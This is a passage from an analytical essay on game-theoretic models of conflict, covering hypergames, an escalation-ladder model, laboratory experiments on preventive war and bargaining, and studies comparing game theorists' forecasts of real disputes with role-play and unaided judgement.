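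Domestic pressure entered some leaders' thinking. *Modelling complex conflicts* quotes what Robert Kennedy reportedly told his brother about the missile crisis, "If you hadn't acted, you would have been impeached." Bueno de Mesquita and Morrow report Morrow's statistical finding that American presidents were more likely to offer the Soviet Union significant arms-control concessions when economic conditions threatened their re-election. They also describe work by Kenneth Schultz suggesting that open debate between parties pushes democratic leaders towards more effective foreign policies. Since modellers can study domestic politics in these ways, the objection to unitary actors applies mostly to particular models, although a two-level game still treats each parliament or faction as having settled preferences.

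### What the repairs cost

Each of these models requires more information from the analyst. In a game with two players and two choices each, each player can rank the four outcomes in 24 ways if there are no ties, which gives 576 possible games. A hypergame contains one such game for each side, which gives 331,776 combinations. If each side also has a picture of how the other sees the game, the model contains four games and there are about 110 billion combinations. Trencsenyi and colleagues stop at three levels of such beliefs because people seldom seem to reason further. In the 49 studies they reviewed, practical applications often used a simplified version of the theory.

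With this much freedom, a modeller can explain almost anything. Suppose both states really have the ordinary Chicken payoffs and move at the same time. Each may wrongly think the other is "tough" (it prefers a clash to backing down, so it always stands firm) or "timid" (it prefers a compromise to victory, so it always yields). A state that thinks its opponent is tough will yield, and one that thinks its opponent is timid will stand firm.

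| What A thinks of B | What B thinks of A | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Tough | Tough | Both yield |
| Tough | Timid | A yields, B stands firm |
| Timid | Tough | A stands firm, B yields |
| Timid | Timid | They collide |

All four outcomes are possible even though the real payoffs never change. A historian who knows how a crisis ended can therefore always make the hypergame fit by choosing the players' beliefs afterward. The hypergame explains the outcome only if there is independent evidence of those beliefs, such as cabinet minutes or intelligence assessments from before the outcome.

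Waiting for the sides to discover their mistakes may not help either. *Hypergames and Cyber-Physical Security for Control Systems* (2018) points out that players have no reason to correct a false belief when everyone does what the others expect. This happens in the two middle rows. If A wrongly thinks B is tough and B wrongly thinks A is timid, A sees B stand firm and B sees A yield, so each thinks it was right about the other.

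The extra freedom does less harm when the model is used for advice. An adviser who doesn't know what the other side believes can use the table to warn that the last row is the dangerous one and suggest ways to avoid it. Advisers rarely have time for anything better. Bennett quotes the game theorist Ken Binmore's remark that they "must cobble together what models they can" because decision-makers need answers immediately. The problem is serious for prediction. *International Relations Theory and Game Theory* treats it as a possible trade-off between a model's complexity and its empirical robustness, and in its abstract criticises modellers for having tended to favour elegance over evidence.

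### A ladder without payoffs

A modeller can also build a model that requires less information. *Impartial Combinatorial Games and the Nuclear Escalation Ladder* (Garg, 2026) removes payoffs altogether. Its model is based on the strategist Herman Kahn's picture of a crisis as a ladder with 44 rungs. Two sides take turns, and each must climb between one and *m* rungs per turn. The side that reaches the top, which represents nuclear use, loses.

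Suppose *m* is 2. A side with one rung left has to cross the nuclear threshold, so it loses. A side with two or three rungs left can leave its opponent with one, so it wins. A side with four rungs left loses because it must leave its opponent with two or three. The losing distances are therefore 1, 4, 7, 10 and so on. For any *m*, they are one more than a multiple of *m* + 1. If peace is ten rungs below nuclear use, the side that starts to escalate can't avoid losing against perfect play. If peace is eleven rungs below, that side can win by climbing one rung and leaving its opponent with ten.

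The result is relevant to the old question of whether governments make crises safer by creating more options between peace and nuclear war. In this model, an extra rung can help or harm the side that escalates first, depending only on arithmetic. But the result depends on the rule that a side must climb on its turn. A side in a losing position would wait if it could. The sides also cannot step down, although Garg accepts that de-escalation is always an option in a real crisis.

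Garg also tries to include linked conflicts, one of Bennett's missing dimensions, by letting the sides choose which of several ladders to climb. If two separate crises are each one rung from the top, the side that moves next wins by using nuclear weapons in one crisis, which forces its opponent to make the final move in the other. It is hard to see why a government would regard this as winning.

Garg calls the results "structural, not predictive" and notes that the model leaves out how much each side cares about the stakes. The model shows that a finer escalation ladder is not necessarily safer, but it gives no reason to expect real governments to behave like the players.

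### How much of conflict theory the repairs absorb

Trencsenyi (2025) reports the complaint that game models leave out social context and dehumanise the people involved, and describes hypergames as a response to similar concerns. Hypergames can represent some of what conflict theorists describe. For example, the overconfidence that Collins finds in polarised groups is close to the last row of the table, where each state thinks the other is timid and they collide. Drama theory can represent anger after an atrocity, and two-level games can represent a split between a peace faction and a war faction.

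These models, however, assume what conflict theorists try to explain. A hypergame starts with a false belief about the enemy, while Collins tries to explain how gatherings, rumours and atrocities produce such beliefs. A two-level game starts with organised factions, while Dahrendorf asked what allows people with a shared interest to organise at all. The models can therefore represent much of what conflict theorists say about a conflict at a given moment, but little of what they say about how it developed.

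Conflict theorists can't simply fill the gap, because they have seldom measured how fast hostility or solidarity changes. But where they do make a definite claim, a modeller could use it and test the result. In the earlier example, anger at the burning of a village narrowed the bargaining range from 0.25 to 0.1. If Collins is right that such feelings stay high for about three months and then fade, the range should then widen again and settlements should become more likely, as long as there are no further attacks and nothing else changes. Researchers could check this against the dates of attacks and ceasefires, provided they fixed the three months in advance instead of choosing the period that fitted best.

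## Experiments on whether people bargain and fight as the models say

Historians can rarely find out what a cabinet's payoffs were. In a laboratory, the researcher decides who the players are, how much money each outcome pays and what each player knows, and then checks whether people do what the equilibrium predicts. Because these are set in advance, the researcher cannot choose payoffs or beliefs afterwards to fit the outcome. But laboratory experiments leave out most of what conflict theorists write about, since the subjects are usually strangers at separate computers with no group to be loyal to and no past injuries to avenge.

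### Wars over a coming shift in power

Quek (2013), in *Rationalist Causes of War*, turned Fearon's commitment problem into a game for 70 Harvard students. Two "countries", A and B, bargain over a prize of 10 points. A demands a share, and B either accepts or goes to war. If B accepts, A makes a final demand in a second stage and B chooses again. The countries are equally strong in the first stage, so a war then leaves each with 3 points after losses from fighting. By the second stage A is stronger, and a war leaves A with 5 points and B with 1.

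In half of the rounds, the computer held A to its first demand. A should then demand 7, which leaves B the 3 points it could get from a war, and B should accept. In the other half, A could change its demand and would take 9 in the second stage, so B should fight at once, whatever A has promised.

The students went to war in 59 per cent of the games when A could change its demand and in 20 per cent when it couldn't. After five rounds Quek switched the rule. The war rate rose from 22 to 67 per cent in a single round in the games where A could now change its demand, and fell from 63 to 25 per cent in those where it no longer could. The students also seem to have fought for the reason described in the model. When A was free to change its demand, 89 per cent of wars came in the first stage, and if B let the game continue, A increased its demand 93 per cent of the time.

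Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022), in *Preventive Wars*, found a much weaker effect among students in Nanjing. In their game, a rising player offers a declining player a share of 10 tokens in each of two stages. The declining player can accept or fight for all 20, and fighting costs each player 5. The declining player wins with probability 0.8 in the first stage but only 0.3 in the second. Fighting in the first stage is worth 0.8 × 20 − 5 = 11 tokens to the declining player. The rising player can offer at most 10 tokens in the first stage and has no reason to offer any in the second, so peace is worth at most 10, and the equilibrium is war.

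Three other versions each changed one number. One reduced the declining player's first-stage chance of winning to 0.7, and the other two changed the cost of fighting, to 9 in one and 1 in the other. The last two columns of the table show how often declining players fought in the first stage.

| Version | Value of fighting at once | Prediction | All offers | Offers of all 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
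| High cost of fighting | 7 | Peace | 26.8% | 7.8% |
| Smaller shift in power | 9 | Peace | 41.0% | 25.1% |
| Baseline | 11 | War | 56.6% | 46.8% |
| Low cost of fighting | 15 | War | 71.8% | 65.2% |

The model ranks the four versions correctly. But it predicts no wars in the second row and only wars in the third, while the actual rates differed by 16 percentage points. The model also predicts that the size of the first offer won't matter in the baseline, because no offer there is large enough to prevent war. Yet declining players fought 69 per cent of the time when the offer was below 9 tokens, and 47 per cent when it was 10.

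Caution could explain some of this, because fighting in the baseline means an 80 per cent chance of gaining 15 tokens and a 20 per cent chance of losing 5, and a cautious player might well prefer a certain 10. But it can't explain the second row, where a quarter of the players who were offered 10 tokens turned them down for a gamble worth 9 on average. A sense of fairness doesn't explain it either, because 10 tokens is half the total at stake.

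The players may have followed Quek's model more closely because mistakes lost them a larger share of the stakes. A weakening country that trusted its rival could expect to lose 2 of the 10 points. In the baseline game in Nanjing, a declining player who accepted the best offer gave up only 1 token out of 20 and avoided a gamble.

Abbink and colleagues also let some rising players bind themselves to a second-stage offer. In the model this should end the wars, but it only reduced the rate of war to 44 per cent. Many rising players offered a total of less than the 11 tokens needed, and declining players responded to these low offers by fighting 60 per cent of the time. Even offers of 11 or more led to war 32 per cent of the time. The rising players earned no more on average than those who couldn't commit, while the declining players earned more. A mediator could reasonably advise a rising state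 to bind itself for the sake of peace, but on this evidence shouldn't promise that the state will profit.

### Hidden costs and hidden strength

Quek told half of the students what war would cost their opponent. The others knew only that the cost was a whole number from 0 to 4. The war rate was 40 per cent when students knew the cost and 39 per cent when they didn't. *Rationalist Experiments on War* (Quek 2015) concludes that private information made no significant difference while power was shifting.

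This result is weak evidence against one half of Fearon's theory, because the experiment would probably have come out the same way if the theory were right. When A can change its demand, the model predicts certain war whether or not the costs are hidden. When A can't, it should demand 6 or 7 if the costs are hidden. At 6, only a B with a cost of 0 would fight, so A expects 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 6 = 5.4. At 7, a B with a cost of 0 or 1 would fight, so A expects 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 7, which is also 5.4. A demand of 5 or 8 would be worth only 5. But Quek had given every player a cost of 2, and at that cost B gains nothing by fighting over a demand of 6 or 7, so hiding the costs should have added no wars. Quek rightly limits the finding to this particular kind of private information.

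Carrillo and Palfrey (2008), in *The Compromise Game*, tested private information more severely with 56 Princeton students. Each player had a secret strength from 1 to 100 and chose to fight or retreat. If both retreated, each got a compromise payoff of 50 points in some sessions and 40 in others. If either fought, the stronger player got 95 and the weaker got 5.

In equilibrium everybody fights, however weak they are. Suppose that a compromise pays 50 and that players fight only if their strength is above 40. A player's choice matters only if the opponent retreats, so the opponent's strength must be 40 or less. A player with a strength of 30 would beat about three-quarters of such opponents and should fight, as should anyone above 20. But if everyone above 20 fights, the players who retreat are weaker still, so anyone above 10 should fight too. The same reasoning applies repeatedly until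 nobody retreats.

The students chose to fight about 60 per cent of the time. Nearly all sensibly fought only when their strength was above a certain threshold, but most set the threshold too high. The median threshold was between 36 and 46, depending on the version, while the best response to how the others actually played was between 15 and 26. The students showed little sign of learning over 40 rounds.

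The students therefore fought less than they would have in equilibrium, whereas many players in Nanjing fought when the equilibrium was peace. So people who reason imperfectly don't necessarily fight more than the models predict. However, this game differs from Fearon's model of war. The players can't negotiate a division, and fighting can give them more in total than compromising. When a compromise gives each player 40 points, they get 80 between them by compromising and 100 by fighting. Carrillo and Palfrey say that these payoffs suit competition between firms better than military conflict.

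### What people learn from a challenge

Tingley and Wang (2010), in *Belief Updating in Sequential Games of Two-Sided Incomplete Information*, studied a game closer to an international crisis. A challenger accepts the status quo or challenges it. If challenged, the defender gives way or resists. If the defender resists, the challenger fights or backs down. Each side has a secret value for fighting, which is zero on average. The experimenters varied how much the challenger lost by backing down, much as a leader might lose more after a public promise.

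If challengers lose little by backing down, all of them should make a challenge, so a challenge doesn't show whether a challenger is willing to fight. If they lose a lot by backing down, only those willing to fight should make one. Tingley and Wang give the following predicted and observed rates in their supplementary material.

| Choice | Cheap: predicted | Cheap: observed | Expensive: predicted | Expensive: observed |
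|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger makes a challenge | 100% | 78% | 67% | 71% |
| Defender resists | 77% | 74% | 69% | 70% |
| Challenger then fights | 65% | 83% | 100% | 91% |

The higher cost changed all three choices in the predicted direction, but the threat of embarrassment screened out far fewer bluffers than the model predicts. Challenges fell by 7 percentage points instead of the predicted 33, and the rate at which challengers fought after meeting resistance rose by 8 points instead of 35.

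The subjects also guessed their opponents' secret values after seeing them move. Their guesses were quite accurate after a challenge. In the version where backing down carried a large penalty, challengers' values averaged 0.75 and the guesses averaged 0.77. The guesses were less accurate after an opponent gave way. In the same version, the values of defenders who gave way averaged −1.88, but the guesses averaged −1.36. Walt's objection that people don't revise their beliefs by Bayes's rule is therefore partly right. These subjects revised their beliefs in the right direction, but not far enough when an opponent gave way.

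Quek's dissertation includes separate experiments on signals whose cost the sender must pay no matter what happens later. Players with more resolve were more likely to send such signals, as the theory predicts, but receivers did not reliably respond as the senders expected. A government that spends money on a show of force may therefore overestimate how much its rival will learn from it.

### Allowing for mistakes

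Many of these results fall between what the equilibrium predicts and what people would do by choosing at random. Quantal response equilibrium, which Richard McKelvey and Palfrey proposed in 1995, is designed for such cases. In this model, people choose better options more often than worse ones, but not always, and each player takes the others' mistakes into account. In the usual version, the probabilities of choosing options 1 and 2 satisfy

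ln(*P*₁/*P*₂) = λ(*U*₁ − *U*₂)

where *U*₁ and *U*₂ are the expected payoffs. If λ is 0, people choose at random. As λ grows, they come closer to always choosing the best option. If λ is 1 and fighting is worth 1 more than accepting, a player fights 73 per cent of the time.

This explains why the war rate in Nanjing rose gradually with the value of fighting, but the formula doesn't fit the exact numbers with a single value of λ. There, 7.8 per cent of players fought for a gamble worth 7 instead of taking 10, which implies a λ of about 0.8. The formula then predicts that 98 per cent would fight when the gamble was worth 15, but only 65 per cent did. Adding caution about risk to the model could improve the fit, but it would also add another number to estimate.

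Carrillo and Palfrey compared several such corrections. Quantal response explained why players fought more often when they had already seen their opponent retreat than when they had to imagine it. The best fit came from combining it with "cursed equilibrium", in which players underestimate how closely an opponent's action depends on what that opponent knows. In the compromise game, they fail to realise that a player who retreats is probably weak. Parameters estimated from sessions with one compromise payoff also predicted behaviour well in sessions with the other, so the good fit was not just a result of choosing parameters to match the data. Models based on altruism or fairness did badly because they predict that everybody fights or everybody retreats.

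These corrections mainly replace perfect calculation with imperfect calculation, and a conflict theorist could fairly say that they still leave out anger.

### Conversation and past fights

Some of the Nanjing results bear on conflict theory. When players could message each other for two minutes before each round, preventive wars fell from 57 to 29 per cent, although the messages were not binding and the equilibrium was still war. In every version without binding offers, the rising player also announced a number as its plan for the second stage. This had no detectable effect on the declining player's choice, so the conversation must have done more than convey a promise.

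The chat may have created some goodwill between the players, as Collins's account of solidarity would suggest, or it may just have helped them agree on what was fair. Many pairs settled on 5 tokens in each stage, and declining players who had chatted rejected a first offer of 5 half as often as those who had not. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by letting some pairs talk about anything except the game. In an experiment on deterrence, Tingley and the political scientist Barbara Walter also found evidence that costless words may matter more than most bargaining models assume.

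In another version, the same two people played all 20 rounds together, and wars fell to 37 per cent. A declining player was more likely to fight if the pair had fought before, and once Abbink and colleagues allowed for this, the size of the first offer no longer seemed to matter. A conflict theorist would expect this if fighting creates hostility, but it would also happen if some pairs included a more aggressive player. To tell the difference, an experimenter would have to cause a first fight in randomly chosen pairs and see whether those pairs then fought more than the others.

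Repetition can also encourage fighting. Quek describes an experiment by Michael McBride and Stergios Skaperdas in which the winner of a conflict gained an advantage in later rounds, and subjects fought more when the game was more likely to continue. In the Nanjing experiment each round started afresh, so a player could build a reputation but couldn't permanently weaken an opponent. The prospect of more rounds probably encourages peace in the Nanjing game and fighting in the other, and conflicts between states can contain both incentives.

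### Whether groups correct individual errors

In three large experiments, Joshua Kertzer, Marcus Holmes, Brad LeVeck and Carly Wayne found that groups were about as prone as individuals to three biases that can make leaders more hawkish (*Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making*, 2022). The biases were thinking less of a proposal because an adversary made it, assuming that a harmful act was deliberate, and taking bigger risks to avoid a loss. The result held whether groups had a leader or decided as equals, and diverse groups were no better. This weakens one possible defence of treating a state as a unitary actor, which is that governments decide in groups and groups might catch mistakes that one person would miss.

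In *Team Equilibrium in Crisis Bargaining Games*, Kim, Palfrey and Zeidel (2025) had teams play a poker-like bluffing game, and varied the payoffs, team sizes and voting rules. The teams' behaviour departed from the standard equilibrium. The researchers applied a theory in which team members want the same thing, but each makes some private error in judging the options, and the voting rule turns their judgements into a decision.

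Voting can remove errors if members make them independently. If each of three members picks the better option 73 per cent of the time, a majority will pick it about 82 per cent of the time. But if the better option is to fight and fighting needs a unanimous vote, the team will fight only 39 per cent of the time. Voting also can't remove an error that most members share, such as distrust of anything the enemy proposes. This may be why groups did no better than individuals in the experiments by Kertzer and colleagues.

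Experiments on individuals are therefore reasonable evidence about small groups, at least for biases of this kind. That gives some support to treating a cabinet as one decision-maker, though not as a rational one. None of these experiments tests what happens when factions in a government want different things.

### Students, small stakes and states

One objection to these experiments is that a student who might lose a few dollars is a poor substitute for a minister deciding on war. Abbink and colleagues accept that losing a few yuan is not comparable to losing hundreds of millions of lives. Quek replies, in the supplement to the published article, that Fearon's predictions apply to all decision-makers, not just national leaders, and depend on the relative size of the payoffs, not their absolute size. Quek adds that small stakes may make the commitment problem look weaker than it is, because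 people should worry more about a broken agreement when lives depend on it.

The point about payoffs is correct within the model, since multiplying every payoff in Quek's game by a million would leave the equilibrium unchanged. But the payoffs in real wars don't all grow in proportion. A nuclear war would increase the losses from fighting far more than the value of most disputed territory, and when Abbink and colleagues raised only the cost of fighting, preventive wars almost disappeared in the later rounds. Larger stakes will strengthen the commitment problem only if the danger of trusting a rival grows at least as fast as the losses from war.

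Quek also looked for the same reasoning in records of Japanese leaders' meetings from July to December 1941. At the July conference with the emperor, the leaders accepted that their plans might lead to war with America, but they did not argue that they must fight before they grew weaker. The United States imposed an oil embargo in August, and in September they made this argument repeatedly. The navy's chief of staff, Nagano, warned that oil and other supplies were running down every day. According to the conference papers, concessions would only bring further American demands, until Japan had to "lie prostrate at the feet of the United States".

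The change after the embargo is good evidence that the commitment problem influenced Japan's decision. Quek chose the case partly because the shift in power was unusually sudden and clear, so the case can't show how often such shifts lead to war. The records also don't settle why Japan's leaders found concessions so hard to accept. The prime minister, Tojo, feared for Japan's status as well as its oil. In November he said he feared that Japan would become "a third-class nation" if it just waited.

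## Forecasts of real disputes by game theorists and by role-players

Unlike a laboratory game, where the experimenter writes the rules, a real dispute requires a forecaster to work out the options and payoffs from an incomplete account. Kesten Green, a New Zealand business researcher, tested whether game theorists forecast such disputes better than students who rely on their own judgement or students who act the dispute out.

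Green opens the 2002 article with an example from business. In 1999 New Zealand split up its state electricity generator, and a private competitor, Contact Energy, wanted to know how firms would behave in the new market. Its executives role-played the managers of the generating companies, but acted so differently from how they expected such managers to act that they ignored the result. According to one of Contact's managers, game theory then proved "no help at all", and the role-play turned out to have been right. One manager's recollection is weak evidence, but Green found little better. He wrote to 474 addresses, mostly of game theorists, asking for evidence that game theory predicts real conflicts, and none of the 18 replies contained anything substantial.

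### Six disputes

Green used six real disputes that few people would recognise, and disguised most of them. All participants received the same short descriptions and chose the most likely decision from a list. A forecast counted as accurate if it matched what the parties had decided.

He asked 558 game theorists to take part, and 21 of them made 99 forecasts. Another 290 people, mostly students, made 207 forecasts using unaided judgement: they read the description and chose an answer without any special method. A further 933 people acted out the disputes, producing 158 forecasts. Averaged across the six disputes, 37 per cent of the game theorists' forecasts were right, compared with 28 per cent for unaided judgement and 64 per cent for role-play. Random choice would have been right 27 per cent of the time.

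The game theorists' lead over unaided judgement came from a single dispute, between the board of a drug company and the consumers of one of its products. They forecast the board's decision correctly 84 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for the role-players and 34 per cent for unaided judgement. Nobody in this role-play represented the consumers, so the board members never faced an opponent. In *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, Armstrong (2002) recalculated the averages without this case and found 28 per cent for the game theorists, 27 per cent for unaided judgement and 61 per cent for role-play.

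Armstrong had a reason to exclude this dispute, since he had argued a year earlier that role-play suits disputes in which the parties interact. But it was the only dispute that the game theorists had won, and he excluded it after seeing the results. He also wasn't neutral, since much of the role-play data came from his own earlier experiments. Green suggests another explanation of the same case, based on the economist Herbert Gintis's view that people calculate their self-interest in anonymous markets but behave quite differently when they deal with each other directly. If that is right, game theorists forecast best in disputes with the least strategic interaction.

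### Eight disputes

*Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) also left out the drug company and added three disputes. Green now called the role-plays simulated interactions, because people act out the parties to a dispute together and the forecaster uses their decision as the forecast. The table gives the percentage of accurate forecasts.

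| Dispute | Chance | Unaided students | Game theorists | Simulated interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists demand government support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| American football players demand a share of revenue | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| Appliance maker wants to sell through supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| Telephone company tries to take over another | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Steel managers disagree about new plants | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
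| Employee contests her pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
| Iraq and Syria dispute the water of the Euphrates | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses strike over pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| **Average** | **28** | **31** | **31** | **62** |

These figures come from 354 forecasts by students, 101 by 23 game theorists and 105 from simulated interactions. The results surprised people who work on conflict. Before giving talks on the subject, Green and Armstrong asked 77 audience members what accuracy they expected. The median answers were 30 per cent for unaided novices, 40 per cent for simulated interaction and 50 per cent for game theorists.

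Simulated interaction is more accurate if the forecaster runs several sessions and takes the most common result. This gave the right answer in seven of the eight disputes, compared with three for the game theorists' most common answer. The exception was the Dutch artists' protest, where the government gave in to the artists but the most common role-play result was a different decision that Green judged similar. To allow for such near misses, he had five people rate from 0 to 10 how useful each possible answer would have been. Simulated interactions averaged 6.6, game theorists 4.3 and random choice 4.1.

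Only one of the eight disputes was between states. In 1975 Syria was filling the reservoir behind its dam on the Euphrates, which reduced the flow to Iraq. Both countries were massing troops on the border when Saudi Arabia called them together. Forecasters had to predict whether Iraq would declare war, Iraq would bomb the dam, or Syria would release more water, which is what happened.

The game theorists did well here. Six of their eight forecasts were right, and eight people choosing at random would do as well only about once in fifty tries. Nine of the ten simulated interactions were right, but the samples are too small to show that simulated interaction is more accurate. If the two methods were equally good, luck alone would produce a lead at least this large for simulated interaction about 40 per cent of the time.

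The case is a poor test of forecasting war, though, because a forecaster who always predicted peace would also have got it right. The scoring was also slightly uncertain. Most of the five raters thought none of the three options fully matched what happened, partly because the option Green counted as correct implied that Iraq would get enough water.

### How to run a simulated interaction

In the procedure Armstrong (2001) explains in *Role Playing*, the forecaster writes a description of about a page, covering the parties, their goals, their past relations and the decision they face. Each player reads a role first and then the description. The players improvise in character until they reach a decision or run out of time, and each writes down what they think the decision was. The order of reading affected the outcome in an experiment by Linda Babcock and colleagues, in which 47 pairs read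 their roles in a legal case before the facts and 47 pairs read them after.

Green's role-play of the nurses' dispute had two managers, two union negotiators and a mediator. They wore name badges, introduced themselves in character and arranged their own meetings. If the two sides had not agreed after 30 minutes, they had to accept the mediator's help, as a new employment law required in the real dispute. Most sessions lasted between 45 minutes and an hour. Green also ran two sessions with experienced negotiators, managers and mediators. Neither group had reached an agreement after an hour and a half, but when he asked what would have happened next, both chose the correct decision.

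Armstrong recommends about ten sessions, half with one description and half with another, so that the result does not depend on one writer's wording. The forecast probability of a decision is the share of sessions that end in it. These probabilities can be useful even when the most common result is wrong. In one negotiation, between a publisher and the academic society behind one of its journals, the contract was cancelled. Role-play gave cancellation a 42 per cent chance, while unaided judgement gave it 12 per cent. The role-play figure would have given a negotiator good reason to take precautions.

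Armstrong argues that the method works because each move in a dispute is a reaction to the one before. An analyst who has an 80 per cent chance of predicting each move correctly will get four in a row right only 41 per cent of the time. Role-players make the moves themselves instead of having to predict them. Schelling, though a game theorist, took a similar view in 1961, when he wrote that people organise such games partly because no straightforward analysis will predict the outcome.

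A later experiment is better evidence that the interaction matters. In *Role thinking*, Green and Armstrong (2011) tested the common advice to imagine yourself in the other side's position. They asked 27 naval postgraduate students and 103 undergraduates to think about how each party would see the situation and then forecast its decision. Over nine disputes, the naval students were right 31 per cent of the time and the undergraduates 33 per cent, compared with 28 per cent for guessing. When groups of novices acted out the same disputes, 60 per cent of their decisions matched the real ones.

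Acting out the roles therefore helped far more than thinking about them, which was almost useless. The role-players also worked in groups and could correct each other's mistakes, but this seems unlikely to explain such a large gap, since collaboration did not help when Green and Armstrong tried it with another forecasting method.

Role-playing probably works less well for disputes with many parties, such as those involving an alliance of thirty states. Every four years from 1908, students at Washington and Lee University in Virginia held a mock convention to predict whom the party out of power would nominate for president. They were right 13 times out of 18 up to 1984. From 1936, when opinion polls began, the mock convention and the polls each picked the nominee eight times out of twelve, so this large and laborious role-play did no better than polling.

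War planners used role-play before Green tested it on eight disputes, though less systematically. Armstrong cites David Halberstam's account of senior American officers who acted out the bombing of North Vietnam. They found that limited bombing would fail and that not bombing at all would be better. The president chose limited bombing, which failed. People tend to remember such exercises when they turn out to be right, so this one is weak evidence of how often role-play predicts correctly.

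### Forecasting from similar cases

Experts often compare a new conflict with an old one, but they usually choose the comparison casually. Green and Armstrong (2007) proposed a more disciplined method in *Structured analogies for forecasting*. Each expert lists similar past cases, rates how similar each one is to the present dispute, and matches its outcome to one of the possible decisions. An administrator then derives the forecast from these answers. For the Euphrates, an expert might list several earlier quarrels over dams, rate each one, and note whether it ended in an attack or in a release of water.

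Green's doctoral thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts* (2003), reports that structured analogies were right 45 per cent of the time over the eight disputes. The 2007 article gives 46 per cent, compared with 32 per cent for experts who used no method. Among experts who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one, 60 per cent of forecasts were accurate, about the same as for simulated interaction. This last figure may overstate the method's accuracy, because disputes that bring several familiar cases to mind may also be easier to forecast. Structured analogies still look attractive for a foreign ministry, which has plenty of people with relevant experience and may not have time to organise ten role-plays.

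### The argument over what Green had tested

In comments published in the same journal as the 2002 article, Ido Erev and three co-authors, and separately Paul Goodwin, suggested that game theorists might be better at forecasting some types of conflict than others. In response, Green found five studies in which researchers had used game theory to predict real conflicts, and looked for similar disputes, such as quarrels over a shared resource. On his three new disputes, the game theorists averaged 39 per cent, up from 26 per cent on the earlier five, while simulated interaction scored 63 per cent. But the game theorists' scores on the three were 0, 43 and 75 per cent, so we can learn little from the higher average about which types of dispute they forecast better.

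Green may also have picked disputes that are unusually hard for game theorists to forecast. Armstrong had warned in 2001 that researchers who use past events may choose ones that would surprise an expert. He suggested checking whether role-play had its largest advantage in the disputes that were hardest for the other method, as it should if the choice was biased. Green measured the advantage by the share of game theorists' errors that simulated interaction removed. In the Euphrates case, for example, errors fell from 25 to 10 per cent, a reduction of 60 per cent. The average reduction was 45 per cent for the four hardest disputes and 49 per cent for the four easiest, so there is no sign of bias on this test.

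It can't rule out a bias in the kinds of dispute Green considered, however. He accepts that by choosing cases with readily available information, he may have left out ones that suit game theory. Erev, Roth and colleagues later pointed out that a single well-chosen example can show that people don't always reach equilibrium quickly, but that this kind of design is less suited to showing how useful a theory is as an approximation. To assess that, they tested theories on randomly selected games. Researchers could similarly draw crises at random from a historical catalogue.

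There were also only eight disputes. Armstrong replied that 21 game theorists were enough, because each was forecasting other people's behaviour and could draw on knowledge of many people. That is reasonable, but it doesn't address the small number of disputes. Simulated interaction beat the game theorists in all eight, which would have a 1 in 256 chance of happening if each method were equally likely to win each time. This is fairly strong evidence about similar disputes, but much weaker evidence about wars, because most of the eight concerned pay or business.

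The game theorists spent nearly 40 minutes on each dispute, including reading time, and the data suggest that an extra half-hour wouldn't have helped. In the 2002 data, those who took up to 25 minutes were right 36 per cent of the time and those who took more than 40 minutes were right 40 per cent of the time. In the combined data, the slower forecasters did slightly worse. More experienced game theorists did no better than newcomers, and most of those Green asked said that more time would not have changed their answers. The data can't show how well a game theorist would do with a month and access to area specialists.

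Game theorists also do not necessarily use game theory to make their forecasts. Green had five economics students rate how far the game theorists' explanations of their forecasts showed that they had applied the theory, and the average rating was 2.2 out of 10. Forecasts rated at least 3 were right 48 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for the rest, but a gap of this size could easily be due to chance. Green later acknowledged that there was no evidence that any of the game theorists had built a formal model. He had defined game theory from the start as what game theorists do when they face a practical forecasting problem.

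This definition suits a manager deciding whom to hire, but not someone who wants to know whether the bargaining model or Chicken predicts anything. Testing that would require forecasts from models written down in advance, and Green has argued with Bueno de Mesquita about the record of such models. Some game theorists refused to take part because they thought prediction was the wrong task. One wrote that finding a situation that resembles Chicken is informative but does not tell you what real players will do. Another thought the theory could at best explain some phenomena. Other game theorists, including Dixit and Skeath in their textbook, recommend game theory for predicting what people will do, so Green was testing a claim that some in the field make.

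Armstrong thought that even the game theorists' small lead in 2002 might come from their general experience, and suggested testing this on similar adults without their training. Green reports something close to this test in *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts*. The 106 forecasts by conflict experts using unaided judgement were little better than novices' forecasts or guesses. These experts scored about 32 per cent and game theorists 31 per cent, so knowing game theory seems to have added nothing to the game theorists' forecasts of these disputes.

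Replying to the commentators in *Embroiled in a conflict*, Green (2002) suggested that other uses of game theory may be ill founded if it can't forecast. This is partly right, since advice to make a threat depends on how the other side is expected to respond. But it goes too far, because good advice doesn't always require an accurate forecast.

Some criticisms concern role-play. According to a blog summary, *Game Theory, Game Theorists, University Students, Role-Playing, and Forecasting Ability* (2016), one commentator, Bolton, argued that a designer needs game theory to set up a role-play. Few designers need to solve for an equilibrium, but all must decide who the parties are, what they want and what they can do, which is also how a modeller begins. A mistake at this stage could ruin either kind of forecast. For six of the eight disputes, the list of possible decisions was written after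 the outcome, when it was easier to know what to include. Green himself called for more tests on unresolved disputes.

### Interaction, emotion and conflict theory

The success of simulated interaction supports an idea shared by many conflict theorists, that people's decisions depend on what happens when they deal with the other side, in ways that are hard to work out beforehand. It doesn't show that their wider theories are right, because Green's students didn't use Dahrendorf's conditions for forming a group or Collins's feedback loops. They read a page about a dispute and argued with each other for an hour.

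It is less clear whether emotion is part of this. Green thinks role-play brings emotion into the forecast, and Bennett turned to it for a similar reason when he tested drama theory. Role-players can become emotional. Philip Zimbardo stopped a famous prison simulation early because he feared a "jailer" would hurt a "prisoner". But Green didn't measure how angry his negotiators were or whether the angrier groups made better forecasts. An experimenter could test this by having half the groups meet face to face and the other half exchange written offers through a messenger. If both did equally well, the accuracy would come from the exchange of offers, which a good enough game model might be able to reproduce.

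An hour of role-play, like the laboratory games, leaves out most of what conflict theorists think drives a long war. The outcome of each of the eight disputes depended on a single decision, usually made at or after a meeting, so none tested whether role-players can predict what two sides will do after months of killing.

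## Forecasting models of political bargaining

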